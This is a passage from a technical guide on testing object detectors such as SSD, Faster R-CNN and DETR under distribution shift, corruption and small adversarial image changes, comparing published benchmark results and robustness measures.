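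The class definitions also have to match. COCO-O uses COCO's own 80 classes, but a tester who combines two existing data sets has to reconcile their definitions. For example, COCO labels a cyclist "person", whereas Cityscapes has a separate class, "rider". Suppose a street scene contains 80 pedestrians and 20 cyclists, and a COCO-trained detector finds all 100 and labels them "person". Scored against the Cityscapes labels, its precision for "person" is only 80%, although every label is correct by COCO's definitions. Merging "person" and "rider" into one class before scoring solves this.

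Some classes may also be too rare to test. *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery* (Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli, 2025) describes a benchmark covering three climate zones that kept only classes appearing at least 30 times in every zone, which left 16 of the original 60. A report should list the remaining classes and recalculate the clean score for those classes alone, to avoid the problem that made Google's two scores hard to compare.

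People labelling the new images should follow the original data set's written rules, including those for tiny, crowded and half-hidden objects. If the original labellers ignored distant cars and the new ones box them all, recall falls even though the detector hasn't changed. In Zhao and colleagues' project, at least two other people checked each annotation. The work took about 15 minutes per image, or more than 650 hours for 2,632 images, but this included fitting a 3D model to each object, which a detection test doesn't need.

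The target images must stay out of training. Three of Zhao and colleagues' annotators checked the training set and removed images that looked too much like the test images. With video, the tester should assign whole sites or days to either training or testing, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. As in a corruption test, the tester should keep the confidence threshold that was set on the original images.

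Finally, the report gives the scores side by side, with the size of each test set. These are Mao and colleagues' results for two detectors that both use a ResNet-50 backbone:

| Test images | Number of images | Faster R-CNN | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (clean) | 5,000 | 37.4 | 42.0 |
| Weather | 961 | 25.1 | 30.0 |
| Painting | 954 | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Handmade | 961 | 16.3 | 15.7 |
| Cartoon | 1,996 | 13.9 | 12.3 |
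| Tattoo | 918 | 10.1 | 11.6 |
| Sketch | 992 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| Mean of the six domains | 6,782 | 16.4 | 17.1 |

The tattoo images contain only 1,489 objects, fewer than 19 per class on average, so scores for individual classes would be unreliable.

### Which detector is more robust depends on the measure

DETR has a slightly higher mean in the last row than Faster R-CNN. But its clean score was also higher, and it retains 41% of that score (17.1/42.0), compared with 44% for Faster R-CNN (16.4/37.4).

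Mao and colleagues prefer a third measure, effective robustness. Detectors that do better on COCO usually do better on COCO-O too, so an improvement on COCO-O may only reflect a generally better detector. Effective robustness is the part of the shifted score that the clean score doesn't predict. To get the prediction, Mao and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores of 11 classic detectors. Its slope was 0.45, meaning that each extra point on COCO went with about 0.45 of a point on COCO-O. They then defined

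effective robustness = shifted mAP − 0.45 × clean mAP

Effective robustness is 16.4 − 0.45 × 37.4, or about −0.4, for Faster R-CNN and 17.1 − 0.45 × 42.0, or −1.8, for DETR. DETR has the higher absolute score but a lower retained share and lower effective robustness.

The last two measures are closely related, because the formula can be rewritten as

effective robustness = clean mAP × (retained share − 0.45)

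Effective robustness is positive whenever a detector retains more than 45% of its clean score, but its size also grows with the clean score. It can therefore rank detectors differently than the percentage retained does. In the supplement to *COCO-O* (2023), YOLACT's score falls from 30.4 to 16.8 and CenterNet2's from 56.1 to 29.5. YOLACT retains more of its score (55% against 53%), but CenterNet2 has the higher effective robustness (4.3 against 3.2).

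The 0.45 slope applies only to COCO, COCO-O and the strict COCO average. A maker who tests on harbour photographs would have to run many detectors on both sets of images to fit a new slope, which isn't worth the effort for most makers.

The choice of domains can also reverse the ranking. On the weather images, DETR scores 30.0 against 25.1 and retains more of its clean score, 71% against 67%. Its poor effective robustness comes from the other domains, and the mean weights all domains equally, so tattoo images count as much as snow images. On these figures, DETR is the better choice for a road camera, even though Mao and colleagues reasonably describe it as more fragile overall.

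Each measure suits a different reader:

- **Buyers** need the absolute score in the domain most like their own site, plus the misses and false alarms at the threshold they will use.
- **Developers** comparing training methods should look at effective robustness, which shows whether a method did more than raise scores everywhere.
- **Validators** need the clean and shifted scores for each domain, because they can calculate everything else from those.

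Readers who have seen only a detector's clean score can use retained share to judge how much to discount it. Like rPC, retained share can make a weak detector look better than it is. SSD retains 46% of its clean score, more than Faster R-CNN or DETR, but its score of 13.6 on COCO-O is the lowest of the 53 detectors in the supplement's larger comparison.

### Unfamiliar images or harder ones

All of these measures compare one detector on two sets of images, so they can't show whether the second set is unfamiliar or just difficult. For their satellite benchmark, Al-Emadi and colleagues also trained detectors on the target domain, so their results can separate unfamiliarity from difficulty.

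One part of the benchmark covers buildings in flooded areas of the United States and India, which the detector has to find and label as damaged or undamaged. A Faster R-CNN trained on the American images scored 25.5 on American test images and 1.3 on Indian ones, a 95% drop. A Faster R-CNN trained on Indian images scored only 4.5 on the same Indian test set, so most of the drop reflects images or labels that are hard even for a locally trained detector, rather than the change of country.

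Al-Emadi and colleagues' performance drop compares the two detectors on the same target images:

performance drop = (score after local training − score after training elsewhere) / score after local training

For Faster R-CNN in India, this is (4.5 − 1.3)/4.5, or 71%. They trained six detectors, from Faster R-CNN to the text-prompted Grounding DINO and GLIP, and tested them in all three parts of the benchmark:

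| Target images | Training images | Performance drop, range over six detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Tropical zone | One other climate zone | 36–49% |
| Dry zone | One other climate zone | 7–25% |
| Temperate zone | One other climate zone | 41–56% |
| Floods in India | Floods in the United States | 51–72% |
| Floods in the United States | Floods in India | 61–93% |
| One of four hurricanes | One other hurricane | 53–86% |

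The small drop for the dry zone is probably misleading. Its training set had about 43,000 labelled objects, against more than 117,000 in each of the other zones, so the locally trained detector was a weak baseline. Grounding DINO scored 11.0 on the dry images when trained on the two other zones together, slightly more than the 10.8 it scored when trained on the dry zone alone.

Training on several sources also helped with hurricanes. On images of Hurricane Florence, GLIP scored 19.0 on average after training on one other hurricane, 30.7 after training on three others, and 40.8 after training on Florence itself. Adding sources also added training images, so the improvement may not be due entirely to variety.

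Few makers have the resources to train a second detector just for a report. Those that train one can tell a buyer how much the detector would gain from labelled images of the buyer's own site. Without a second detector for comparison, a maker should call the difference a drop in score and not attribute all of it to domain shift.

### How much of the loss is a matter of labels

Matching the classes by hand removes the obvious conflicts, but a detector may still lose points for a reasonable label that the target data set doesn't use. Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, tried to measure this loss. They trained a separate Faster R-CNN on each of four data sets and tested each one on all four. COCO and Objects365 contain many kinds of everyday scenes, while Cityscapes and BDD100K contain only driving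 scenes.

Every combination was scored twice. Closed-label scoring counts only classes that have the same name in both data sets. Open-label scoring keeps the predicted boxes but replaces each predicted label with the most similar label in the target data set, provided that the two names have a cosine similarity of at least 0.6, computed with a language-and-image model called CLIP. The increase from the closed-label score to the open-label score estimates how much mismatched labels lower the score.

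The table gives five of the twelve combinations, with scores converted to a 0–100 scale. The last column is the rise divided by the gap between the closed-label score and the score of a detector trained on the target.

| Trained on | Tested on | Closed-label | Open-label | Trained on the target | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects365 | COCO | 28.6 | 32.2 | 37.6 | 40% |
| COCO | BDD100K | 13.1 | 16.0 | 29.8 | 17% |
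| COCO | Cityscapes | 20.6 | 23.5 | 40.2 | 15% |
| BDD100K | Cityscapes | 27.5 | 28.7 | 40.2 | 9% |
| Cityscapes | COCO | 1.5 | 3.0 | 37.6 | 4% |

Open-label scoring added between 1.2 and 3.6 points in all twelve combinations. That closes a large part of the gap between two general collections with different vocabularies, but almost none of the gap when a detector trained only on street scenes has to find objects in kitchens. Transfer also depends heavily on direction. A COCO-trained detector is mediocre on street scenes, but a detector trained on street scenes is nearly useless on COCO. A developer who publishes results for only one direction could therefore badly mislead readers about how similar two domains are.

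These shares are rough. Both scores should use the same list of classes, but the closed-label scores cover only the shared classes, while the scores in the "trained on the target" column cover all the target's classes. The paper is also inconsistent. Its column headings and abstract support the directions given here, but much of its discussion reverses them. A separate table gives gains of 15 and 25 points for two combinations where the main results show about 3. The method is worth copying, but the exact figures need confirmation.

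A maker can apply the same idea on a small scale. After matching the classes, the tester checks by eye about a hundred detections that have a good box but a label marked wrong, and counts how many of the labels are defensible. If most are, the maker should document that the detector uses different names for the objects, which is a much less serious warning than that it can't recognise them.

### Equal losses can hide different failures

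Zlotnikov and colleagues compared five detectors' results on ContextShift with their results on COCO-O. On COCO-O, all five lost between 49.6% and 50.8% of their score. On ContextShift's edited photographs, however, the number of missed objects per image rose by 23.5% for the least affected detector and by 71.8% for the most affected.

The rise in misses was measured on altered COCO photographs, not on COCO-O's cartoons and sketches, so it doesn't prove that the five detectors fail differently on COCO-O. But it is a good reason to report the changes in misses and false alarms next to the change in mAP. Reporting them takes little extra work once the target images have labels.

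Zlotnikov and colleagues also checked whether the detectors had found the missed objects but given them low confidence. In the test with new backgrounds, they counted the objects that had at least one roughly correct box, whatever its confidence. Against the least typical backgrounds, that number fell by 22.5%, while the confidence of the remaining boxes fell by about 3%. Most of the lost objects no longer had a usable box, so lowering the confidence threshold at a new site would recover few of them.

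Ordinary test sets already contain some of this shift. Zlotnikov and colleagues sorted the objects in unedited COCO photographs by how often each kind of object appears in that kind of scene. For the least typical fifth, AP was 23% to 35% lower than for the middle fifth, depending on the detector. A maker with no new images could run the same comparison on an existing test set if a person or a scene classifier labels the type of scene.

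### Large pretrained and text-prompted detectors

COCO-O was very hard for all but a few detectors of 2023. Mao and colleagues tested more than 100 detectors and found that changing the backbone made far more difference than changing the later parts of the network. The detectors with the highest effective robustness had all been trained on extra data. GLIP-L, a text-prompted detector, ranked 25th of 53 on COCO but third on COCO-O, where it scored 48.0 points, down from 51.4 on COCO.

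Since then, the best detectors have closed the gap between their scores on COCO and COCO-O. The table combines results from *DINOv3* (2025) with results from *RT-DETR-World* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) for text-prompted detectors designed to run in real time.

| Detector | Text-prompted | COCO | COCO-O | Retained | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World, small | Yes | 38.2 | 11.9 | 31% | −5.3 |
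| YOLOEv8, large | Yes | 45.4 | 19.8 | 44% | −0.6 |
| YOLO-World, large | Yes | 46.0 | 27.3 | 59% | +6.6 |
| OV-DEIM, large | Yes | 45.9 | 43.3 | 94% | +22.7 |
| RT-DETR-World, base | Yes | 47.2 | 46.2 | 98% | +24.9 |
| Co-DETR on EVA-02 | No | 65.4 | 63.7 | 97% | +34.3 |
| Plain-DETR on DINOv3 | No | 65.6 | 66.4 | 101% | +36.8 |

Text prompts alone don't make a detector robust. The small YOLO-World scores lower on COCO-O than the old SSD. The large YOLOEv8 scores less than half as much on shifted images as another text-prompted model with a similar clean score. RT-DETR-World uses a small DINOv3 backbone, and its base version processes 41 images a second on a modest data-centre chip. High scores on COCO-O therefore no longer require a model as large and slow as the one in the last row.

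That last detector does slightly better on COCO-O than on COCO, even though sketches and tattoos are no easier to recognise than photographs. COCO-O is probably easier in other respects. Its scenes are less crowded, with 3.9 labelled objects per image against about 7.3 in the COCO photographs that Zlotnikov and colleagues used. Older detectors couldn't benefit from this because they failed on the unfamiliar styles. A retained share near 100% shows that the styles no longer cause the newest detectors much trouble, but the shift could still be lowering their accuracy.

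### Whether the new domain is really new

Mao and colleagues warn that large pretrained detectors may do well on COCO-O because they were trained on similar images. COCO-O's images came from public search engines, so the training data of a model trained on a large part of the web could include the same pictures, and almost certainly includes other cartoons and sketches. An ordinary COCO-trained Faster R-CNN has been trained on far fewer such images, so COCO-O is a larger domain shift for it than for the pretrained detectors.

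An experiment with image classifiers suggests that this exposure matters a great deal. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) divided a huge web collection into natural photographs and renditions, such as drawings, and trained CLIP on only one kind. On the other kind, its performance fell to about the level of models trained on ImageNet, a much smaller collection, so the size of the training set didn't make up for the missing domain. Earlier results are consistent with this. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), most of the models with clearly positive effective robustness were trained on far more data than the rest, but some models with extra data showed no benefit.

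GLIP shows a similar pattern among detectors. It kept 93% of its clean score on COCO-O, whose styles are common on the web. Satellite images of floods are much rarer there, and on these GLIP scored 51% lower in India and 61% lower in the United States when trained in another country than when trained locally. These losses and the COCO-O figure come from different kinds of comparison, and GLIP lost no more than any of the other five detectors in either country. Still, its COCO-O result is not a good guide to how it will perform on satellite, X-ray or thermal images.

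A detector's good score can still be useful if the detector was trained on similar images. For example, a publisher who wants to find objects in cartoons benefits from a detector trained on millions of them. But the score is misleading when the detector's maker presents it as evidence that the detector can handle any new kind of image.

The same problem can arise with much smaller training sets. Training on repainted photographs, which improved results on artificial corruptions, also raised Faster R-CNN's COCO-O score from 16.4 to 20.4. One of COCO-O's six domains is paintings, which resemble the repainted photographs, so the method had an advantage on that domain. A careful report would give the score with and without the paintings.

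Zhang and colleagues set a fairly good example of disclosure. They removed images that overlapped with the test sets from their training data, marked the detectors that had trained on COCO photographs, and explained that COCO-O therefore tests new styles rather than new classes. But they checked only the roughly 1.1 million images they used to train the detector, not the far larger collection used to pretrain its DINOv3 backbone.

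A report on a pretrained detector should describe both stages of training. For each, it should name the image collections, give the date collection ended, and state whether they include the target domain. It should also state whether anyone searched them for copies of the test images, how, and how many they found. If the backbone's maker hasn't released its training images, the report should say so, because readers will otherwise assume that somebody checked them.

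The safest test uses private images recorded after the whole model was finished, since none of them can have been in its training data. They may still show scenes similar to those in the training data, and the report must include this too. An entry might read: "Target test: 600 frames from two harbour cameras, recorded in March 2026, after training ended. The backbone's training images are not public and probably include other harbours."

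## Why single-shot detectors are called fragile, and what comparisons show

SSD has a reputation for failing easily when images differ from its training data. People who repeat this usually blame its single pass, its default boxes, its small input image, the early-layer features it uses for small objects, its low confidence scores, or the light backbones that developers pair with it. Experiments that change one of these at a time show that SSD is clearly weak on small objects, but that most of its other performance drops are about as large as those of other detectors with similar backbones.

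### One stage against two

In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, the second stage of Faster R-CNN gave no protection against image corruption, though in principle it might correct mistakes that a single pass makes on a poor image. The comparison with RetinaNet is a good test because RetinaNet adjusts default boxes in one pass, as SSD does, and both detectors had a ResNet-50 backbone. On corrupted COCO images, RetinaNet's score fell from 35.6 to 17.8. It kept 50.1% of its clean score, and Faster R-CNN kept 50.2%.

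RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN also score nearly the same on the cartoons, sketches and bad-weather images of *COCO-O*, at 16.6 and 16.4. Mao and colleagues then changed one part of each detector at a time. The neck combines feature maps of different resolutions, and the head turns the result into classes and boxes.

| Part changed | Faster R-CNN, COCO-O score | RetinaNet, COCO-O score |
|---|---|---|
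| Neck | 15.1–16.8 | 15.4–16.9 |
| Head | 16.4–18.6 | 16.5–17.3 |
| Pre-training of the same ResNet-50 | 15.5–19.0 | 16.0–18.1 |
| Backbone | 16.4–24.9 | 16.6–25.2 |

The top scores in the last row come from PVTv2-B2, a transformer backbone, which added 8.5 points to Faster R-CNN's COCO-O score and 8.6 to RetinaNet's. It also raised their clean scores by about 8 points, but the benchmark's trend line predicts a gain of only 3.7 points on COCO-O from a rise of that size. More than half of the COCO-O improvement is therefore extra robustness. Changing how the same ResNet-50 was pre-trained also mattered more than changing the head.

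These results show that using a single pass does not in itself make a detector fragile, but they don't rule out that SSD is fragile. The original SSD lacks RetinaNet's feature pyramid, a neck that passes information from the coarse grids back to the fine ones, so it could still have weaknesses that RetinaNet doesn't.

### SSD on the same backbone as other detectors

In the fairest available test of SSD, Arani and colleagues trained eight detectors on COCO with the same backbone (HarDNet-68), the same 512-pixel input and nearly the same training recipe, then applied the fifteen standard corruptions. The table shows their published scores averaged over the five severities. ThunderNet is a light two-stage detector, and FCOS and NanoDet are one-stage detectors without default boxes.

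| Detector | Clean | Corrupted (mPC) | Kept, all corruptions | Kept, Gaussian noise | Kept, JPEG | Kept, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 29.9 | 16.7 | 56% | 51% | 59% | 81% |
| FCOS | 36.5 | 20.9 | 57% | 53% | 63% | 82% |
| NanoDet | 33.6 | 19.3 | 57% | 55% | 64% | 82% |
| ThunderNet | 27.3 | 16.4 | 60% | 57% | 69% | 83% |
| DETR | 29.6 | 17.8 | 60% | 55% | 73% | 85% |
| YOLOv2 | 22.2 | 13.4 | 60% | 57% | 68% | 84% |

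(The table omits two detectors. CenterNet's corruption results repeat DETR's number for number, and the clean score given for TTFNet in this test doesn't match its score elsewhere in the paper.)

SSD kept the smallest share of its clean score, but it trailed the other detectors by only one to five points. Two published tests of Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 differ by almost four points on the same measure, so a gap of this size could come from differences between training runs. SSD also scored slightly higher on corrupted images than the two-stage ThunderNet.

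The differences between corruptions may be more informative than the average. SSD did about as well as the other detectors in fog, which leaves outlines intact, and fell furthest behind under JPEG compression, which destroys fine detail. This is possibly because SSD depends more on fine detail, but Arani and colleagues did not test this.

They also trained all eight detectors on BDD100K's American driving scenes and tested them on Cityscapes, which shows mostly German streets. With boxes counted as correct at an IoU of 0.7, SSD's score fell from 26.2 on BDD100K to 20.1 on Cityscapes. SSD had the third-best score on both data sets but ranked sixth in the share of its BDD100K score that it kept, at 77%. ThunderNet kept the largest share, 87%, but still scored lower than SSD on Cityscapes. BDD100K includes night scenes and Cityscapes doesn't, so easier lighting may have offset part of the loss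 for every detector.

This version of SSD differs from the one most people have. It takes a larger image than SSD300, has a newer backbone than VGG-16 and, according to the paper's overview of the detectors, includes a feature pyramid. The results are therefore good evidence about SSD's method of predicting boxes, but weaker evidence about an SSD300 from 2016.

### Default boxes that don't fit

Developers choose the default boxes to suit the objects in the training set. Liu and colleagues made them smaller for COCO than for PASCAL VOC because COCO's objects tend to be smaller. On a 300-pixel image, the smallest boxes in the COCO version are about 21 pixels wide.

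During training, SSD matches each object to the best-fitting default box and to any others whose IoU with the object is above 0.5. Only matched boxes are trained to detect the object. A 10 × 10 pixel object has an IoU of at most 100/441, or 0.23, with any default box, so it is matched to only one, whereas a larger object is usually matched to several. To detect the small object in use, the network has to shrink that box to less than half its width. If a new site has many objects of a size that was rare in training, SSD has had little training in finding them.

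Experiments support the concern about size but not the one about shape. Liu and colleagues found that SSD is very sensitive to object size but very robust to objects' proportions, because its default boxes come in several shapes. Removing the tallest and widest boxes lowered mAP on PASCAL VOC by only 0.6 points, and removing the moderately tall and wide ones as well lowered it by another 2.1 points.

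Arani and colleagues changed the widths and heights of the default boxes by random amounts. The largest changes reduced SSD's score by 9.8%, from 29.9 to about 26.9, but raised ThunderNet's by 1.8% and YOLOv2's by 3.7%. SSD evidently depends more on well-chosen boxes than the other two do, although one random draw at each level of change is weak evidence. The test also used ordinary COCO images, so it doesn't measure what happens when the objects change and the boxes stay the same.

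A maker can check how well the default boxes fit the objects at a new site without running the detector. The maker resizes the labelled images to the input size and calculates the share of objects whose best IoU with any default box is below 0.5. If that share is much higher than in the training set, the detector will probably miss more objects, and the maker may need to retrain it with different boxes.

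### Small images and small objects

Shrinking an image to 300 pixels removes detail before the network processes it, which hurts any detector. Arani and colleagues trained eight detectors at several input sizes. At 256 pixels, SSD reached 73% of its 512-pixel score, ranking fifth of the eight by this measure. FCOS reached 77% and ThunderNet 54%.

Many comparisons of SSD with two-stage detectors ignore input resolution. When Liu and colleagues compared SSD300 with Faster R-CNN, Faster R-CNN received images of about 1,000 × 600 pixels, nearly seven times as many pixels as SSD300 received. If Faster R-CNN detects distant pedestrians better than SSD300, the gap may mostly reflect this difference in resolution. Enlarging SSD's input to 512 × 512 pixels raised its COCO score on small objects from 5.3 to 9.0, while its score on large objects rose only from 39.6 to 41.9.

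Resolution doesn't explain all of SSD's weakness on small objects. *Speed/accuracy trade-offs for modern convolutional object detectors* (2016) compared SSD with two region-based detectors, Faster R-CNN and R-FCN, using the same backbones and a 300-pixel input for all three. SSD was typically very poor on small objects but competitive on large ones, where it did better than the other two with the lighter backbones.

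The usual explanation for SSD's weakness on small objects is that the fine grid it uses for them comes from an early layer, whose features describe edges and textures better than whole objects. A feature pyramid adds information from later layers. In Arani and colleagues' test, SSD scored 9.9 on small objects, compared with 18.3 for FCOS, also a one-stage detector, and 7.8 for the two-stage ThunderNet. A detector can therefore be much better than SSD at small objects without a second stage.

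Liu and colleagues later added a "zoom out" step to SSD's training, which places each photograph on a larger blank canvas so that its objects become smaller. This raised SSD300's score on COCO from 23.2 to 25.1 and improved its results on small objects in particular. They suspect that SSD benefits more than Faster R-CNN from altered training images because Faster R-CNN's second stage already makes it less sensitive to small movements of an object. If they are right, an SSD trained without enough variety would be more fragile than a Faster R-CNN trained the same way, but they did not run that comparison.

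### Light backbones

SSDs on phones and cameras often use MobileNet, whose first version has about 3 million parameters, compared with nearly 15 million for VGG-16. The choice of backbone has a large effect on clean performance, although *Speed/accuracy trade-offs* found that SSD depends less than its rivals on how well the backbone classifies images. When Arani and colleagues tested SSD with nine backbones, it scored 21.5 on COCO with MobileNet-v2, 29.9 with HarDNet-68 and 32.6 with VoVNet-39, the highest of the nine.

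A light backbone may also make SSD less robust, but this is less certain. Faster R-CNN lost about 18 points to corruption whatever its backbone. If SSD's loss were also constant, the MobileNet-v2 version would lose about 13 points, as the HarDNet-68 version did, and keep only 39% of its clean score. But the Faster R-CNN results come from large backbones, and Arani and colleagues ran their corruption test only with HarDNet-68.

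The results on COCO-O are more encouraging. A detector with a MobileNetV2 backbone kept 45% of its clean score and one with ShuffleNetV2 kept 51%, about the same as or better than the trend for classic detectors. But neither was an SSD, and COCO-O tests new styles rather than noise or blur. A maker who uses MobileNet should run the corruption test on the finished model rather than quote results from a larger version.

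### Scores below the threshold

On a poor image, a correct box may score too low to pass the confidence threshold. This can happen to any detector with a fixed threshold, and SSD doesn't seem unusually prone to it. When Arani and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.01 to 0.4 on clean images, SSD's average recall fell by 41%, compared with 43% for FCOS and 40% for NanoDet.

SSD also had the most reliable confidence scores of the eight detectors. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 4.1 percentage points, compared with 18.5 for DETR and 21.6 for FCOS. It also stayed relatively well calibrated on corrupted images. But a well-calibrated detector becomes less confident as its accuracy falls, so more of its boxes drop below a fixed threshold, and the user gets more misses but fewer confident mistakes.

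Arani and colleagues didn't repeat the threshold test on corrupted images, so the number of objects SSD loses this way is unknown. A maker can find out by counting misses on those images at both the normal threshold and 0.01.

### Results on foreign images

SSD's last place among 53 detectors on COCO-O isn't strong evidence of fragility, because SSD was also last on ordinary COCO photographs. Its COCO-O score was about what the trend line for classic detectors predicts from its clean score of 29.5. It also used a VGG-16 backbone, while many of its competitors had newer and larger ones, some with extra training data. The comparison didn't include SSD with a modern backbone, so it can't show how much of the low score is due to SSD's design and how much to its age.

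Mao and colleagues also list an SSD that scored 42.0 on COCO and 18.7 on COCO-O. The 42.0 is probably mAP@50, because Liu and colleagues' two versions of SSD300 scored 41.2 and 43.1 on that measure. Comparing the 42.0 with the 29.5 would suggest a large difference between two models that may be almost equally good.

Images unlike the training data can also cause false alarms. For *A Study on the Robustness of Object Detectors in Aqua-Farming* (2025), Biswas, Khairate and colleagues trained five detectors, including SSD-MobileNet and Faster R-CNN, to find fish in images from a camera above a tank. When run on everyday photographs from COCO, PASCAL VOC and ImageNet, all five detected fish that weren't there. Even YOLOv8l, which they judged the best, had a 56% false positive rate on COCO in the version that also outlines each fish. They show SSD-MobileNet's rates only in a graph.

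Biswas and colleagues suggest that SSD-MobileNet makes these errors because its features are too shallow and it can't use the wider scene to recognise background. They attribute Faster R-CNN's errors to its region proposals, and those of the transformer RT-DETR to its attention to the whole image. Since RT-DETR can use the wider scene and still made the same kind of error as SSD-MobileNet, these explanations aren't convincing without an experiment to separate them.

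The training images are a simpler explanation. They showed fish in tanks and almost nothing else, so the detectors had little chance to learn what isn't a fish. Adding everyday photographs to the training set reduced false alarms for all five detectors, which fits this explanation. But it can also make a detector worse at outlining fish. When Biswas and colleagues added half as many everyday photographs as fish images, YOLOv8l's outlining score on fish like those it was trained on fell from 92% to 41%.

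### Where SSDs are still in use

There seems to be no public count of SSDs in use in 2025 and 2026. The best evidence that they are still used is that suppliers offer them, as Amazon does in SageMaker. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) calls SSD well suited to vehicles, surveillance, robotics and mobile devices, but that is not evidence that it is used in them. Researchers in the fish-farm study considered SSD-MobileNet for a working system but preferred YOLOv8l.

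Speed on small computers is one reason to keep an SSD. On a Jetson Xavier, a computer for robots and vehicles, Arani and colleagues' SSD processed 36 images a second using 8-bit numbers, while FCOS processed 13. NanoDet processed 33 and was more accurate than SSD on both COCO and BDD100K, so speed alone is no longer a good reason to choose SSD for a new product. Many of the SSDs still in use are probably in older products whose owners have had no pressing reason to replace them.

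### What a report on an SSD can say

Developers can state some of a detector's weaknesses as measured facts, but should present others as expectations. Some of these weaknesses apply equally to other detectors of similar size and training.

| Statement about an SSD | Support |
|---|---|
| It is much less accurate on small objects than on large ones | Measured in several studies |
| It confuses similar classes, such as animals, more often than the older R-CNN | Measured by its designers on clean images |
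| Its accuracy depends on well-chosen default boxes | Measured on clean images |
| It loses slightly more than other detectors to noise and JPEG compression | Measured once, with small differences |
| It will miss more objects if their sizes differ from those in training | Inferred from the default boxes |
| A MobileNet backbone makes it more sensitive to corruption | Inferred from tests of larger backbones |
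| It raises false alarms because it ignores the wider scene | Proposed but not tested |
| It loses about half its score on corrupted or unfamiliar images | Measured, and typical of older detectors |
| It misses distant objects when the input is only 300 pixels wide | True of any detector with that input |

A report that cites published figures should name the backbone, input size and training data behind each one. A maker who infers a weakness but hasn't tested it can write "we expect more misses on objects under 20 pixels, but have not measured them". A buyer can work out what to test from that, but can't learn from "SSDs are fragile" whether a longer lens, different default boxes or a new backbone would help.

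## Measuring performance under small adversarial changes to the image

Changes too small to see can make an ordinary SSD detector miss nearly everything in an image. To measure this weakness, a tester specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change, runs several strong attacks within those limits, and plots mAP against the size of the permitted change, increasing it until mAP is close to zero. The result depends heavily on the tester's skill. One published defence for SSD lost almost all of its reported score when other researchers changed a single setting of the attack.

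### The threat model

For this kind of test, the threat model expresses what the attacker may change as a budget in a stated norm. (Printed patches and altered objects need other limits, such as the area of the patch, and a separate test.)

Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, sort attacks by their goal. The table adapts their list and adds a figure that would show the harm most directly:

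| Attacker's goal | How the attack works | Figure to report next to mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Erase objects | Lowers the confidence of boxes on real objects | Share of objects missed |
| Invent objects | Raises the confidence of boxes on background | False alarms per image |
| Relabel objects | Raises the score of a wrong class | Share of objects with a wrong label |
| Misplace boxes | Moves or resizes the predicted boxes | mAP at a stricter IoU threshold |
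| Cause any error | Raises the detector's whole training loss | Misses and false alarms |
| Slow the detector | Creates so many boxes that duplicate removal takes too long | Processing time per image |

The extra figure matters most when the detector reports objects that aren't there, because a false box that ranks too low to affect AP can still set off an alarm.

White-box attackers have the network's weights, and black-box attackers know nothing about its internals. Grey-box attackers fall in between and may know the architecture but not the weights. An attacker without the weights can compute the attack on a different detector, called a surrogate, and hope that it transfers to the target.

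White-box tests are relevant even to makers who keep their weights secret, because many products start from a public backbone. Li, Chen and Hu (2023) found in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* that attacks transfer more easily between detectors with the same backbone and different heads than between detectors with the same head and different backbones. But a shared backbone doesn't guarantee that an attack will succeed. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, an attack computed on a Faster R-CNN reduced RetinaNet's mAP by 19% but reduced that of FCOS and DETR by only about 7%, although all four detectors used ResNet-50.

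Good performance under black-box attacks is a poor predictor of performance under white-box attacks. In a comparison of seven detectors, a YOLOv3 with a MobileNet backbone had the smallest average loss from attacks computed on other detectors, 4% of its mAP. It had the largest loss, 43%, when the attacker used the same method with access to its weights.

### How an attack finds a damaging change

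The attacker looks for the change δ that maximises the loss L while staying within the budget ε and keeping every pixel value valid. There are too many possible changes to try them all, but the software used to train the network can calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses this information repeatedly. (The name comes from minimising, though the attacker here climbs.) For a budget that limits each value separately, known as the ℓ∞ norm, one step is

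δ_new = clip(δ + α × sign(gradient of L), −ε, ε)

where α is the step size. Suppose the budget is 8 grey levels on the 0–255 scale, the step size is 2, and a pixel value starts at 120. If the gradient keeps favouring a higher value, the pixel goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128 and then stays there, because the clip function cuts off anything beyond the budget. If the gradient changes direction along the way, as it often does once other pixels have moved, the value can come back down. For an ℓ2 budget, the tester moves the image along the gradient and, if the total change gets too long, shrinks all of it in proportion.

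The choice of L determines what the attack damages, because a detector's training loss has one part for classes and another for box positions. Li and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD on each part alone and on a weighted sum of both, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 grey levels. On PASCAL VOC, an ordinary SSD fell from 76.2 mAP@50 to 1.3 under the class attack, 5.3 under the position attack and 1.4 under the combination. Faster R-CNN fell from 80.4 to 0.2 or less under all three, so its second stage gave no protection here either.

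All three attacks make an undefended detector nearly useless, but a defended detector can resist some attacks much better than others. An SSD trained on attacked images scored 20.7 under the class attack and 37.7 under the position attack. A developer who tested it with only the position attack would report a score almost twice as high as one who used only the class attack.

Testers can use *art.estimators.object_detection*, an open-source module in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox for testing detectors, instead of writing their own software. It lets them select losses for classification, box position, "objectness" (whether a box contains any object) and the region proposals of a two-stage detector. SSD has no region proposals, so testers have to choose from the losses it has and should record which ones the attack used.

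### Converting a budget into grey levels

A budget such as "ε = 3" means nothing without the norm, the pixel scale and the image size. For an ℓ2 budget on a colour image with values from 0 to 1, the average change (strictly, the root mean square) in grey levels is

average change = 255 × ε / √(width × height × 3)

A 300 × 300 image has 270,000 values, whose square root is about 520, so a budget of 3 averages 255 × 3/520, or about 1.5 grey levels. The table applies the formula to the budgets in Lébé and colleagues' tests of *LipSSD*:

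| Image size | ℓ2 budget | Average change per value |
|---|---|---|
| 300 × 300 | 3 | 1.5 grey levels |
| 300 × 300 | 5 | 2.5 grey levels |
| 1024 × 1024 | 1 | 0.14 grey levels |
| 1024 × 1024 | 3 | 0.43 grey levels |

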